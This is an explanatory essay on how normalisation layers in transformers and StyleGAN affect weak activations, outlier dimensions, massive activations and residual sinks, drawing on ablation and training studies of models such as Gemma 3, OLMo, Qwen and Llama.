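$$h = x + \mathrm{RMSNorm}(\mathrm{Attention}(x)), \qquad h_{\text{out}} = h + \mathrm{RMSNorm}(\mathrm{MLP}(h))$$

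The developers moved the normalisation to make training more stable. Together with a second change inside the attention layers, this cut their measure of sudden jumps in the gradients from 0.108 to 0.069.

Other models normalise one step earlier. BitNet b1.58, a Microsoft model that restricts its weights to -1, 0 and 1, applies RMSNorm to the MLP's hidden activations just before the output matrix, where the SoLU models had their extra LayerNorm. Alibaba's recent Qwen models use linear attention, a variant that needs less compute, in most of their attention layers. These layers normalise the result of each head (one of several units that work in parallel) before the output matrix combines the results. Differential Transformer, which *Three-Phase Transformer* (2026) discusses as a precedent for its own design, also has a separate RMSNorm for each head.

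| Model | What it normalises before the result joins the stream |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | nothing |
| Gemma 3 | attention and MLP outputs |
| OLMo 2 and OLMo 3 | attention and MLP outputs |
| BitNet b1.58 | hidden activations, including the MLP's neurons |
| Recent Qwen models | each head's result in linear-attention layers; nothing in the MLPs |

Normalising each head separately removes the relative differences in size between heads, which a single divisor would preserve. If one head's result is a hundred times smaller than another's on the same token, dividing each by its own size makes them equal in size. Comparing heads by their raw results would then be misleading, even within a single token.

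Overlooking an output normalisation can cause large errors. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) splits the attention output in OLMo 3 into one part per head and checks whether the parts add up to what the model computes, with 1 meaning a perfect match. The result was 3.05 without the normalisation and 0.9999 with it. Llama 3.1 gave 1.0008 with no correction. The normalisation shrinks the output here, so the raw values overstate the heads' effect about threefold. They would understate it if the raw output were small enough.

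### A layer at a hundredth of its usual strength

Write $m = \sum_i a_i w_i$ for an MLP's output, where $a_i$ is the activation of neuron $i$ and $w_i$ is its output vector. In Gemma 2, according to *Order-Level Attention Similarity Across Language Models* (2025), the normalisation after attention multiplies the output by $(1+\gamma)/\mathrm{RMS}(\cdot)$, where training sets $\gamma$ for each coordinate. The same formula for an MLP gives

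$$\text{update} = \frac{1+\gamma}{\mathrm{RMS}(m)}\; m$$

If every activation falls to a hundredth of its usual strength, $m$ and $\mathrm{RMS}(m)$ fall by the same factor, so the update stays the same.

Take two neurons with output vectors (1, 1) and (1, -1), and set $\gamma$ to zero:

| | Ordinary token | Weak token |
|---|---|---|
| Activations | 3 and 1 | 0.03 and 0.01 |
| MLP output | (4, 2) | (0.04, 0.02) |
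| Divisor | 3.16 | 0.0316 |
| Update to the stream | (1.26, 0.63) | (1.26, 0.63) |

An analyst who records only activations above 0.5 would see both neurons fire on the first token and neither on the second. Ranking the neurons within each token avoids this mistake, because the first neuron ranks highest on both tokens. The threshold would be easier to justify in a pre-LN model, where the second update really would be a hundred times smaller than the first.

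The constant $\epsilon$ limits the effect here too. If $\epsilon$ is 0.000001 and the MLP's output usually has a root mean square of 1, a hundredfold drop in the output shrinks the update by only 0.5%. If the usual root mean square is 0.05, the same drop shrinks the update by about 55%.

A token on which every neuron is weak could arise quite naturally in OLMo 2. Like most current open models, it has gated neurons. Kong, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *Negative Pre-Activations Differentiate Syntax*, write the gated MLP as

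$$y = W_{\text{down}}\big(\mathrm{SiLU}(W_{\text{gate}}\,x) \odot (W_{\text{up}}\,x)\big), \qquad \mathrm{SiLU}(z) = z \cdot \mathrm{sigmoid}(z)$$

Each neuron computes a gate value and an up value from the same input, and its activation is the up value times the SiLU of the gate value. OLMo 2's MLP receives the residual stream without normalisation, so a stream vector a tenth of the usual length makes both values ten times smaller. The activation then falls to very roughly a hundredth of its usual size (the exact factor varies between neurons because the sigmoid in the SiLU changes too). Gemma 3 normalises the MLP's input as well as its output, which rules out this cause, so the whole layer would be weak only if the input pointed in a direction to which few neurons respond. Anyone with the weights can check how often either happens by recording, for each token, the number by which the normalisation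 divides the MLP's output.

### Removing the weakest 92.2%

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire tested whether Qwen3.6-35B-A3B needs its weak activations (*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, 2026). In each layer of this mixture-of-experts model, a router picks a few small MLPs, called experts, for each token, and a shared expert runs on every token. The researchers kept the 320 strongest of the 4,096 neurons in each layer's chosen experts and set the other 92.2% to zero, which raised the loss by 2.9%.

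The experiment ranked neurons separately for each token, so a token with unusually weak activations lost no more neurons than any other. But if a feature added a little to each of the layer's 4,096 neurons, too little to affect which ones ranked highest, keeping only 320 of them would leave about 8% of the feature. The experiment therefore removed nearly all that such a feature could contribute through the expert neurons, and the model still predicted text almost as well as before.

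This is good evidence that the model's average performance depends mostly on strong activations, but weaker evidence that weak ones contain no features. The 2.9% is a net figure, so removing noise may have improved some predictions while removing features made others worse. Qwen3.6's experts also have no normalisation after them, so the experiment couldn't test whether an output normalisation makes weak activations more important.

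The researchers also left the shared expert untouched. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) recalculates the result with it included. The shared expert has 512 neurons, so Goodfire's rule keeps 832 of 4,608 active neurons, or about 18%. When inneratom-ai ranked all the active neurons together instead, it had to keep 12% of them to stay within the same 2.9% rise. That is an average of about 550 neurons per layer, compared with 320 in the original result.

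### The same test on 23 models

The group then fixed the permitted rise in loss at 2.9% and measured how many neurons each of 23 open models had to keep per token. The models ranged from 270 million to 35 billion parameters. Seventeen were dense, meaning that every neuron runs on every token, and six were mixture-of-experts models.

Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, and it also fell with size in the other three dense families. But larger models have so many more neurons that the number they needed went up:

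| Family | Sizes | Neurons kept per token | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

Part of the increase comes from depth, since the smallest Gemma 3 model has 18 layers and the largest has 62. The number of neurons needed in each layer rises about sixfold, from roughly 780 to 4,600, which is still far too many for a person to read through on every token. Whether the result counts for or against neurons as units of explanation depends on the purpose. The falling share suggests that larger models concentrate their activity more, but the rising count makes a full account of a single prediction longer.

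Dense models also seem to depend on far more of their weaker activations than the Goodfire figure suggests. The largest Gemma 3 model could lose 78.5% of its activations within the budget, compared with 92.2% of the expert neurons in Qwen3.6. The two percentages have different bases, because the router in a mixture-of-experts model excludes most neurons before the rest are ranked.

Based on the models' published layer sizes, the Qwen3 counts are about 36% of all neurons in the smallest model and 27% in the largest. This is close to the range for Gemma 3, which normalises its MLP outputs, unlike Qwen3. The similarity provides little evidence about whether normalisation hides features, because output normalisation changes how activations compare between tokens, and the method compares them only within a token.

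The group also found that the router can make expert neurons look more selective than they are. Expert neurons seemed unusually selective because their strongest activations fell on few distinct tokens, but this was true only on the tokens the router sent them. When the group grouped the same tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router, the neurons looked almost as selective in two mixture-of-experts models. The group had not yet run this check on Qwen3.6, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token's identity.

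### What a small average rise can conceal

The loss is the average over tokens of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the correct token. If a model's loss is 2, a 2.9% rise adds 0.058. If this rise were spread evenly over all tokens, the probability of each correct token would fall by only about 6%. But if the whole rise fell on 2% of tokens, the loss on each of them would go up by 2.9, and the probability of the correct token would fall by a factor of about 18.

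A model can lose a rare ability while its average loss barely changes. Arabic script made up 0.13% of the training tokens in the study by Bricken and colleagues. If an ablation raised the loss on every Arabic token by 5, making the correct token about 150 times less likely, the average loss would rise by only 0.0065, or about 0.3%. Bushnaq (2024) pointed out in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that a sparse autoencoder could capture only half or even a tenth of a model's features and still raise the loss by just a small fraction of a unit.

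Bushnaq prefers to convert a rise in loss into the cut in training compute that would cause the same rise. This makes small rises look worse, especially in good models, whose loss is already close to the lowest possible. On the published Chinchilla curve, which relates loss to compute, a 2.9% rise from 2 to 2.058 is equivalent to training with about a third of the compute, while a 2.9% rise from 3 to 3.087 is equivalent to training with about two thirds. By this measure, a fixed 2.9% limit allows more damage in better models, which might explain some of the fall in the share of neurons that larger models need. The conversion is rough because, as Neel Nanda replied to Bushnaq, it is hard to find the right curve for a given model.

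Reasoning suffered in the Goodfire experiment, and Tigges and colleagues restored it with what they call double-negative activations. A gated neuron's gate and up values can each be positive or negative, and the four combinations sometimes have quite different functions, according to Gerstner and Schütze (2026), whose *GLUScope* is a tool for studying these neurons. When the gate and up values are both negative, the signs cancel and the activation is positive. It is usually small, because SiLU never goes below about -0.28. Gate and up values of -1.3 and -3 give an activation of about 0.8, while values of 3 and 3 give about 8.6. A rule that keeps only the strongest activations will therefore tend to discard double-negative ones.

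So at least some weak activations mattered to this model in ways that barely affected the average loss. Reasoning is an obvious place for this to show up, because one mistake can spoil a long chain of steps. If an ablation caused an average of one fatal error per thousand tokens, only about 14% of 2,000-token solutions would avoid one. But these activations are weak because of the shape of SiLU, so they are not evidence that a small divisor had been amplifying hidden features.

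Kong and colleagues give the clearest demonstration that damage can differ even when losses are equal. They studied neurons whose input to the activation function has a distribution far from the bell curve that most neurons show. They call these Wasserstein neurons, after the distance they use to measure this difference. These neurons can separate very similar inputs, and in models with smooth activation functions they often do so with negative values. In Pythia 1.4B, for example, one of them gives "for" and "the" different negative values. After GELU, the more negative value ends up closer to zero, so a small difference remains.

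The researchers took the most unusual 1% of neurons in each layer of Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen3 8B, and replaced negative inputs to their activation functions with zero. As a control, they did the same to enough of the least unusual neurons to raise the loss equally, which took 20% to 50% of each layer's neurons, depending on the model. They tested both versions on pairs of sentences in which only one sentence was grammatical. Changing the most unusual neurons caused large drops in accuracy, while the control left accuracy largely unchanged. In Llama, the extra errors fell on punctuation and words such as determiners and auxiliaries, but not on nouns or verbs.

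The later conference version of *Negative Pre-Activations Differentiate Syntax* reports, however, that the control ablation did more damage than the first one on a set of tests unrelated to grammar, so the two ablations had removed different abilities even though they produced the same loss.

This study, too, is imperfect evidence about weak activations, because some of the activations that the researchers removed may not have been weak. Zeroing a negative gate value changes the SiLU output by at most 0.28, but the neuron then multiplies that output by its up value, which may be large.

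### Do weak activations mean something different?

The ablation studies measure how much a model depends on its weak activations, but they don't show what those activations represent. For SoLU models, Elhage and colleagues reported that after LayerNorm enlarged the weak activations, these brought in unrelated examples. Researchers disagree about whether this is typical of neurons in general.

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata, of Goodfire, estimated from preliminary checks of Qwen3-32B that about 90% of neuron poles have one main job and another 7% or so have two related jobs. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation. Cammarata acknowledges that these numbers depend on how far down the activation range one looks. Weaker activations tend to add related meanings. For example, a neuron for Donald Trump also responds weakly to MAGA hats and to his associates,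 and one for the Titanic responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. If this is typical, an analyst who ignores weak activations will describe a neuron too narrowly but won't miss an unrelated function.

The contrast with the SoLU result may arise partly because Qwen3-32B lacks SoLU and its LayerNorm, which reward a model for keeping spread-out activity faint. The evidence also differs. Elhage and colleagues counted unrelated examples for only one neuron, while Cammarata reports figures from preliminary audits and treats their threshold as flexible.

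In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, written for Anthropic's fellowship programme, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what a neuron adds to the stream as well as what makes it fire. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B fires for both the password cracker John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. These inputs have little in common, but the neuron usefully adds the token "John" in both cases. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

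This result shows a gap in the SoLU test. The person who judged the "left" and "right" neuron asked whether each token fitted the neuron's supposed meaning, but the neuron's output can be helpful even on a token that doesn't fit. This could have been true of some of the weak activations that seemed unrelated.

Shone and Dunlap's check could miss a feature spread over a hundred neurons. Each neuron might contribute a recognisable concept that the others mostly cancel, while their sum points towards something that none of them represents alone. Their work on facts partly addresses this. They found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, but that those neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact, so the information is readable despite being spread out, at least for the facts they tested.

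Not everyone accepts the wider conclusion. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026), from Anthropic, still assumes that each neuron contributes to several features, in ways that depend on context. *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* (Linsefors, 2026) predicts overlapping features in the residual stream but not in the neurons, partly because overlap everywhere would create too much noise. If Linsefors is right, there is no second tier of features spread across MLP neurons that could be hidden, though a feature in the residual stream could still be faint before normalisation.

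A single direction can have different effects at different strengths. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained one vector that steers a language model towards four different tasks when added at four different strengths. A neuron's output vector also has a fixed direction, so later layers could in principle respond differently to weak and strong activations. But Hewitt trained the vector to behave this way, so the result doesn't show that ordinary neurons do.

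### Lost content or a changed divisor

Zeroing weak activations removes whatever they contributed and also changes the divisors in later normalisations. Either change can make predictions worse. The 2.9% figures and the damage that Kong and colleagues measured both combine the two effects, because after an ordinary ablation every later normalisation recomputes its divisor from the altered vector.

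The two-neuron example shows how to separate them in a model that normalises its MLP output. Removing the weak neuron, with activation 1, and keeping the strong one, with activation 3, changes the MLP output from (4, 2) to (3, 3) and reduces its divisor from 3.16 to 3.

| MLP output | Divisor | Update to the stream |
|---|---|---|
| Both neurons | original | (1.26, 0.63) |
| Strong neuron only | original | (0.95, 0.95) |
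| Strong neuron only | recomputed | (1, 1) |
| Both neurons | recomputed | (1.33, 0.67) |

An ordinary ablation compares the first row with the third. The second row shows the effect of losing only the weak neuron's content, and the fourth shows the effect of changing only the divisor. Here most of the change comes from the lost content, but the divisor matters more when the removed neurons make up much of the output. If the removed neurons account for 20% of the output's squared length and are orthogonal to the rest, recomputing the divisor enlarges everything that remains by about 12%.

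In Qwen3.6 the change comes later, since nothing normalises the experts' output directly. Removing activations changes the length of the residual stream, and the next layer divides by the new length. Ablating one layer may have little effect because the stream also holds the output of many other layers, but Tigges and colleagues ablated every layer at once. If the stream lost 10% of its squared length, the next normalisation would make everything left in it about 5% larger. Storing every divisor from an ordinary run and reusing them during the ablation would show how much of the 2.9% comes from this.

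Zeroing weak activations also removes any constant amount they add on most tokens, which later layers may have come to depend on during training. Replacing each weak activation with its neuron's average over weak activations would preserve this constant amount but still remove any feature that varies from token to token.

Gemma 3 and OLMo 2 are better places than Qwen3.6 to look for features that normalising the MLP's output has hidden. An experimenter could take tokens where the MLP's raw output is unusually small and normalise it with a typical divisor instead of the actual one, so that the output stays small. If predictions on those tokens got worse, the model would depend on the enlargement that normalisation usually provides, and an analyst using a fixed activation threshold would be discarding weak activations that matter.

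## Outlier dimensions that set the divisor: StyleGAN and current language models

A single very large value can determine the divisor for a whole vector, however large or small the other values are. The image generator StyleGAN produced such values in nearly every picture, many of them visible as blobs. In language models, a few fixed coordinates of the residual stream have a similar effect. They look like the most important part of the stream before normalisation, but their direct contribution after it may be very small.

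### The droplets in StyleGAN

StyleGAN trains a generator, which makes images, against a discriminator, which learns to tell them from real photographs. The generator builds an image from a stack of feature maps, which are grids with one value per position. Instance normalisation subtracts each map's mean over all positions and divides by its standard deviation, which erases how strong the maps were relative to one another. A learned style then gives each map a new mean and scale. LayerNorm instead computes its mean and standard deviation over the coordinates of one token.

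Karras, Laine and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing and Improving the Image Quality of StyleGAN*, traced a common flaw to this normalisation step. Most StyleGAN images contained a blob resembling a water droplet. Even when the final image showed no droplet, the feature maps had one from a resolution of about 64 by 64 upwards, and it grew stronger at higher resolutions. This was puzzling because the discriminator should have learned to spot such a regular fault. Karras and colleagues hypothesised that the generator had learned to make a strong local spike that dominates the map's statistics, which lets it control the signal's strength elsewhere.

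A numerical example shows how this could work. If a 64 by 64 map has a signal with a standard deviation of either 1 or 2, normalisation returns the same map in both cases, and the difference in strength is lost. If one position is then given a value of 640, it adds about 100 to the variance. The divisor becomes about 10 in both cases, so the signal's standard deviation after normalisation is about 0.10 or 0.20. The signal is much weaker, but the twofold difference remains, and later layers can scale it up again.

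The droplets disappeared when the researchers removed the normalisation, which is good evidence that it caused them. With normalisation in place, the droplet was missing from perhaps one image in a thousand, and those images were severely corrupted, as would be expected if later layers had been trained on a signal that the spike had shrunk. The evidence that the spike carries information about signal strength is less direct. A stronger test would change the height of the spike within one image and check whether the rest of the picture changes as the arithmetic predicts. *Systematic Analysis and Removal of Circular Artifacts for StyleGAN* (2021) attributes the artifacts to the architecture, which it says promotes a selective escalation of activation magnitudes. This is compatible with the hypothesis but doesn't explain what purpose the escalation serves.

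Removing the normalisation altogether slightly improved image quality, but it would have cost users the ability to control coarse and fine aspects of style separately. Karras and colleagues therefore replaced it with a step they call demodulation. A style multiplies input map $i$ by $s_i$, which is equivalent to multiplying the weights that read this map, so $w'_{ijk} = s_i w_{ijk}$. If the inputs are independent with a standard deviation of 1, output map $j$ has a standard deviation of

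$$\sigma_j = \sqrt{\sum_{i,k} (w'_{ijk})^2}$$

and the network divides the weights for that map by $\sigma_j$. This divisor depends on the weights and the style but not on the values in the map, so a spike can't change it. The droplets went away. On a standard error measure for generated images, the score for faces barely moved (4.40 before, 4.39 after), and the score for cars improved from 3.27 to 3.04.

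### Outliers in BERT and GPT-2

In language models, the outliers occupy particular coordinates. In *BERT Busters*, Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues (2021) searched BERT, an early Google language model, for dimensions whose LayerNorm gain and bias were both at least three standard deviations from the average in at least half of the layers. In the base version, two of the 768 dimensions qualify, 308 and 381. Zeroing their gains and biases in all 12 layers changes only 48 parameters, but raised the loss from 2.30 to 4.53. Doing the same to random pairs of other dimensions gave a loss of 2.31.

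Disabling these two dimensions may do damage by rescaling the others, rather than by removing vital information. BERT normalises the sum of the stream and the module's output, so zeroing a gain removes an outlier from the stream itself. The next LayerNorm then divides by a smaller number and enlarges everything else. After fine-tuning without the two dimensions, the model could also make up almost all of the loss with the remaining ones. On a test of sentence similarity, disabling both dimensions after fine-tuning lowered the score by 44.1 points, while disabling them before fine-tuning lowered it by only 1.6.

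The same sort of outlier distorts cosine similarity, the usual measure of whether two vectors point the same way. *All Bark and No Bite* (Timkey and van Schijndel, 2021) found that one to five dimensions dominated it in the later layers of BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and XLNet. In two layers of XLNet, a single dimension accounted for about 99% of the average similarity between random tokens. In the last layer of GPT-2, similarities computed without three of the dimensions explained only 23% of the variance in the original similarities.

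When Timkey and van Schijndel zeroed the dominant dimensions in GPT-2 and XLNet, the predictions hardly changed. Their method explains at least part of the difference from the BERT result. They too zeroed a dimension by setting its gain and bias to zero, but GPT-2 is a pre-LN model, so this stops the next layer from reading the coordinate but leaves it in the residual stream, where it still counts towards the divisor. The experiment shows that the coordinate's direct contribution is small, but it did not remove the coordinate's effect on all the others.

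### Massive activations

*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes values that are larger still but much rarer. In Llama 2 7B, a short input produces about 40,000 activations at a given layer, and at most four of them are massive. The largest is about 2,600, against a median of 0.2. The massive activations occur in two fixed dimensions, and only on the first token and the first full stop or line break. Neither of these dimensions is among the 10 in this model that are large on many tokens.

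Setting the four values to zero raised the model's perplexity (the exponential of the loss) from 5.47 to infinity. Setting them to their averages over other inputs left it at 5.47. The model therefore depends on these values being large, but how they differ between inputs matters little.

Zeroing the two massive values has such a drastic effect because they are large enough to set the divisor. On the first token, they average 2,557 and -1,507. In a stream of 4,096 coordinates, they alone make the divisor about 46, so a typical value of 0.2 becomes about 0.004 before the gain is applied. If the other coordinates have a root mean square of about 0.5, zeroing the two massive values would make the token's other normalised coordinates roughly a hundred times larger.

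In tokens with massive activations, features are visible before normalisation's division and almost gone after it, the reverse of the SoLU case. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) compared such tokens in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*. The tokens' vectors differed before the layer that creates the large values. After that layer, their cosine similarities approached 1, and normalisation turned them into nearly the same sparse vector. In many attention heads, this nearly constant vector makes the token an attention sink, which receives much of the attention regardless of its meaning.

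A single neuron can produce nearly all of this. In each of six models, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, found one coordinate of the normalised input to an early MLP that triggers the massive activations. In Llama 3.2 1B it is coordinate 894. In the example they show, its value on the first token was 8.8, while every other coordinate was below 2 in size. Because the MLP is gated, doubling a coordinate that is already large roughly quadruples the output, and the largest values reach about 400. When coordinate 894 is large, almost all of this output comes from neuron 1417, whose output vector has the same few large entries. (Mao and colleagues dispute part of the explanation by Sun, Canziani and colleagues, which treats SiLU as nearly the identity for these tokens. They found this approximately true in only one of their six models.)

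This second-layer neuron largely sets the first token's divisor in many later layers. A method that measures only what the neuron's output vector adds to the logits would miss this effect. It would also miss how entropy neurons act through the final divisor.

### Residual sinks and their small gains

Massive activations affect a handful of tokens, but some dimensions are large on most tokens. *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (Qiu, Huang and colleagues, 2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, calls these dimensions residual sinks. It proposes that they exist to rescale the other coordinates, an effect it calls outlier-driven rescaling.

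They found residual sinks in four public models with quite different outliers otherwise:

| Model | Attention sinks and massive activations | Residual sinks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | both | dimension 1423, large on most tokens |
| DeepSeek-V3 | both | present |
| Qwen3-Next | weaker sinks, no prominent massive activations | dimension 1572 |
| GPT-OSS | neither on real input tokens | present |

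GPT-OSS includes learned parameters that act as an attention sink, and Qwen3-Next has a gate on its attention output. Both designs remove the need for massive activations, but residual sinks remain. The largest activation in Qwen3-Next's residual stream is 38.5, so an analyst can't find residual sinks by looking for values in the thousands.

The gains suggest that residual sinks do not matter for their content. The gain on outlier dimensions is far below the average, for example 0.006 against about 1, so the next layer reads them at much less than normal strength. In a 24-billion-parameter model that the team trained, dimension 304 was the residual sink, and its gain deviated from 1 in every layer and fell as low as 0.004. The team measured gains only in its own models, though the near-zero gains that *LayerRoPE* found in about 1% of LLaMA-2 7B's coordinates would fit the same pattern. BERT-style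 models have large gains on the outlier dimensions, but they are not a counterexample, because their gain is applied just before the vector enters the stream and so helps to create the outlier. In a pre-LN model, the gain acts on a copy that only the next module reads.

Four coordinates are enough to show the effect. The gains here are (0.006, 1, 1, 1):

| Stream | After division | After gains |
|---|---|---|
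| (100, 1, 1, 1) | (2.00, 0.02, 0.02, 0.02) | (0.012, 0.02, 0.02, 0.02) |
| (50, 1, 1, 1) | (2.00, 0.04, 0.04, 0.04) | (0.012, 0.04, 0.04, 0.04) |
| (10, 1, 1, 1) | (1.97, 0.20, 0.20, 0.20) | (0.012, 0.20, 0.20, 0.20) |
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1, 1) | (0.006, 1, 1, 1) |

In the first row, the first coordinate is a hundred times larger than the other three in the stream, but smaller than them in the next layer's input. The三 other coordinates have shrunk fiftyfold. Over the first three rows, the outlier falls from 100 to 10 in the stream, while its output stays at 0.012. The ordinary coordinates stay constant in the stream, but their outputs grow from 0.02 to 0.20. An analyst comparing these tokens before normalisation would see only the outlier change, although the next layer's inputs differ almost entirely in the other three coordinates.

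Qiu and colleagues prove a general version in their appendix. Let $r$ be the outlier's size divided by the length of the whole vector, let $g_{\max}$ be the largest gain, and suppose the outlier's gain is at most $\delta\, g_{\max}$. Leaving out the small constant in the divisor, the output $y$ satisfies

$$\mathrm{RMS}(y) \;\le\; g_{\max}\sqrt{(1-r^2) + \delta^2 r^2}$$

The proof bounds the mean square of the output, which is $\sum_i g_i^2 h_i^2 / \lVert h \rVert^2$, where $h$ is the stream vector. The outlier's term is at most $\delta^2 g_{\max}^2 r^2$. The other coordinates make up a fraction $1-r^2$ of the squared length, so their terms sum to at most $g_{\max}^2(1-r^2)$.

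With $\delta$ at 0.006 and a largest gain of 1, an outlier with half of the squared length limits the output to at most 0.71 of full size. The limit falls to 0.32 when the outlier has 90% of the squared length, and to 0.10 at 99%. The output reaches this limit if all the other gains are equal, and in the team's baseline model most were close to 1.

### Constant outliers and varying ones

The bound shows that a network can weaken the other coordinates of the vector by enlarging one. It does not show whether a trained network does this differently for different tokens, which matters a great deal to an analyst.

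If the outlier is about the same size on every token and much larger than everything else, the divisor is nearly constant too. Ordinary coordinates then reach the next layer in proportion to their raw size, much as the signal in StyleGAN survived once a spike had fixed the divisor. *Shallow Encoding Emits Deep Memories* (2026) proves this for certain linear-attention heads that apply RMSNorm to their output. It splits the output into a fixed vector $b$ and the remaining content $r_t$, which is perpendicular to $b$. (This $r_t$ is a vector, unlike the ratio $r$ above.) If the content is a tenth as long as $b$, normalisation multiplies it by $1/\lVert b \rVert$ to within about 0.5%, apart from a factor that is the same for every token. A large constant outlier therefore makes raw comparisons between tokens more reliable, even though it shrinks the ordinary coordinates.

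If the outlier varies, raw comparisons fail as they do in the table of four coordinates. Qiu and colleagues describe residual sinks as consistent across inputs, which suggests that at least some of the effect is constant. Repeating an experiment that Sun, Chen and colleagues ran on massive activations would separate the constant effect from the varying one. The experiment would fix the sink at its average on every token, leave everything else unchanged, and test whether predictions get worse. If they don't, the model needs a large divisor on every token but doesn't need the sink to adjust it from one token to the next.

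### Training models without the outliers

To test whether outliers help, Qiu and colleagues trained 2-billion-parameter models on 120 billion tokens. They limited the outliers in some models and gave others another way to rescale. Several models use gated attention, which multiplies the attention output by learned factors that depend on the token. According to *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, this reduces both attention sinks and massive activations, so the role of residual sinks is easier to isolate in these models.

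| Model | Largest activation | Final loss |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary attention | 6,000 | 1.964 |
| Ordinary attention, clipped at 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.970 |
| Ordinary attention, clipped at 100 or 10 | none | diverged |
| Gated attention | 2,800 | 1.957 |
| Gated attention, clipped at 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.958 |
| Gated attention, clipped at 10 | 10 | 1.960 |
| Dynamic Tanh | 73 | 2.216 |
| Dynamic Tanh, gated attention | 32 | 2.041 |
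| Dynamic Tanh, gated attention and a gate after the tanh | 53 | 1.969 |
| Gated attention, PreAffine | 640 | 1.954 |
| Gated attention, GatedNorm | 430 | 1.951 |

Clipping caps values in the stream at a threshold. A cap of 100 made training collapse with ordinary attention, while a stricter cap of 10 raised the loss by only 0.003 with gated attention, a small difference given that the paper lists one loss per setting. Massive activations therefore seem to account for most of the instability.

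The small drop in performance from clipping is only weak evidence that residual sinks hardly matter, because RMSNorm ignores overall scale. Its effect depends on the outlier's size relative to the other coordinates. A network whose activations are capped at 10 can still keep a ratio of 100 to 1 by making its ordinary coordinates about 0.1. For the same reason, the outlier's share of the squared length would be a better measure of rescaling than the largest activation.

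Dynamic Tanh replaces normalisation with a function that acts on each coordinate separately:

$$\mathrm{DyT}(x) = \gamma \odot \tanh(\alpha x) + \beta$$

The tanh acts on each coordinate separately, so an outlier cannot rescale the others. The largest activation fell to 73, as the hypothesis predicts, but the loss rose by about 0.25. Adding a gate on attention and another after the tanh reversed most of that increase, and the resulting loss was 0.018 above that of the GatedNorm model.

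The size of the penalty is open to doubt, because the models had different learning rates. The plain Dynamic Tanh model diverged at 0.001 and trained only at 0.0005, about a ninth of the baseline's 0.0043, and a baseline at the lower rate might also have done worse. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found no penalty at all. They trained 7-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens with a usual learning rate of 0.0003, and Dynamic Tanh reached a perplexity of 10.0 against 10.1 for RMSNorm, while the largest activation dropped from 3,818 to 153. One way to reconcile the two results is that normalisation mainly makes high learning rates possible, but the recipes differ in too many ways to be sure. (Two of the four authors, LeCun and Zhu, had helped to invent Dynamic Tanh, just as the Qwen team had invented the gate that does best in its own comparison.)

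Other results for Dynamic Tanh are also mixed. *Stronger Normalization-Free Transformers* (2025) reports that it matches normalised models and introduces a successor, Derf, that does better. Byun, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Bounded Hyperbolic Tangent*, call such methods fragile in deep networks. In the 64-million-parameter models of *When Does Removing LayerNorm Help?* (2026), Dynamic Tanh had a lower validation loss than LayerNorm after training on 1 million tokens (6.819 against 9.384), apparently because it limited memorisation, but a higher loss after training on 118 million (4.313 against 3.631). All these experiments trained models without normalisation from the start, so they did not test removing it from a finished model.

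The two large studies agree on the narrower question of where outliers come from. In both, the largest values shrink by a factor of 25 or more without a shared divisor. Conversely, *Attention Sinks and Outliers in Attention Residuals* (2026) reports heavier outliers in a design that adds a second normalisation to the path through which layers read earlier outputs.

### Moving the rescaling elsewhere

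The Qwen team used PreAffine to test whether the outlier can move from the residual stream into the weights. PreAffine multiplies each coordinate by a learned factor before RMSNorm and keeps the usual gain after it. In the 24-billion-parameter model, one of these factors reached 7.19, and the gain on the same dimension was 0.06. The network enlarges the coordinate just before the division, which raises the divisor, and then shrinks it again. The peak activation in the stream fell from 1,960 to 988. The divisor is now harder to understand from the stream alone, because a coordinate that has an ordinary size in the stream can still dominate the divisor.

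GatedNorm adds the rescaling explicitly. It takes the normalised vector $y$ and computes

$$y' = \mathrm{sigmoid}\big(W_{\text{up}}\,\mathrm{swish}(W_{\text{down}}\,y)\big) \odot y$$

where swish is another name for SiLU and the two matrices pass through a narrow layer of about 16 units. Each coordinate gets its own factor between 0 and 1, which depends on the token. With this gate in place, the 24-billion-parameter model no longer needed to suppress any dimension: the gain furthest from 1 was 0.73, compared with 0.004 in the baseline.

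The most informative variant uses one gate value for the whole vector. An outlier can only rescale the vector in the same way, because it changes a single divisor that all the coordinates share. The single gate reduced residual sinks about as much as the full gate did, but left the loss close to the baseline's. This supports the idea that the sinks were supplying a common scale factor. It also suggests that GatedNorm's better loss comes from scaling each coordinate differently, which outliers cannot do.

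GatedNorm also improved larger models. It raised the average score across 11 benchmarks from 52.71 to 54.79 for the 24-billion-parameter model, and from 41.73 to 43.11 for a 7-billion-parameter model. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not investigate why training needs this kind of rescaling.

A version of the gate has since reached a released model. LMSYS's *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next* (2026) describes an open model that previews the Qwen4 architecture and has four parallel residual streams. Before each module, as Raschka, in *Gated Residuals*, sets out, the model normalises each stream $R_i$, multiplies it by a gate $g_i$ and takes the average:

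$$x = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{i=1}^{4} g_i \odot \mathrm{RMSNorm}(R_i)$$

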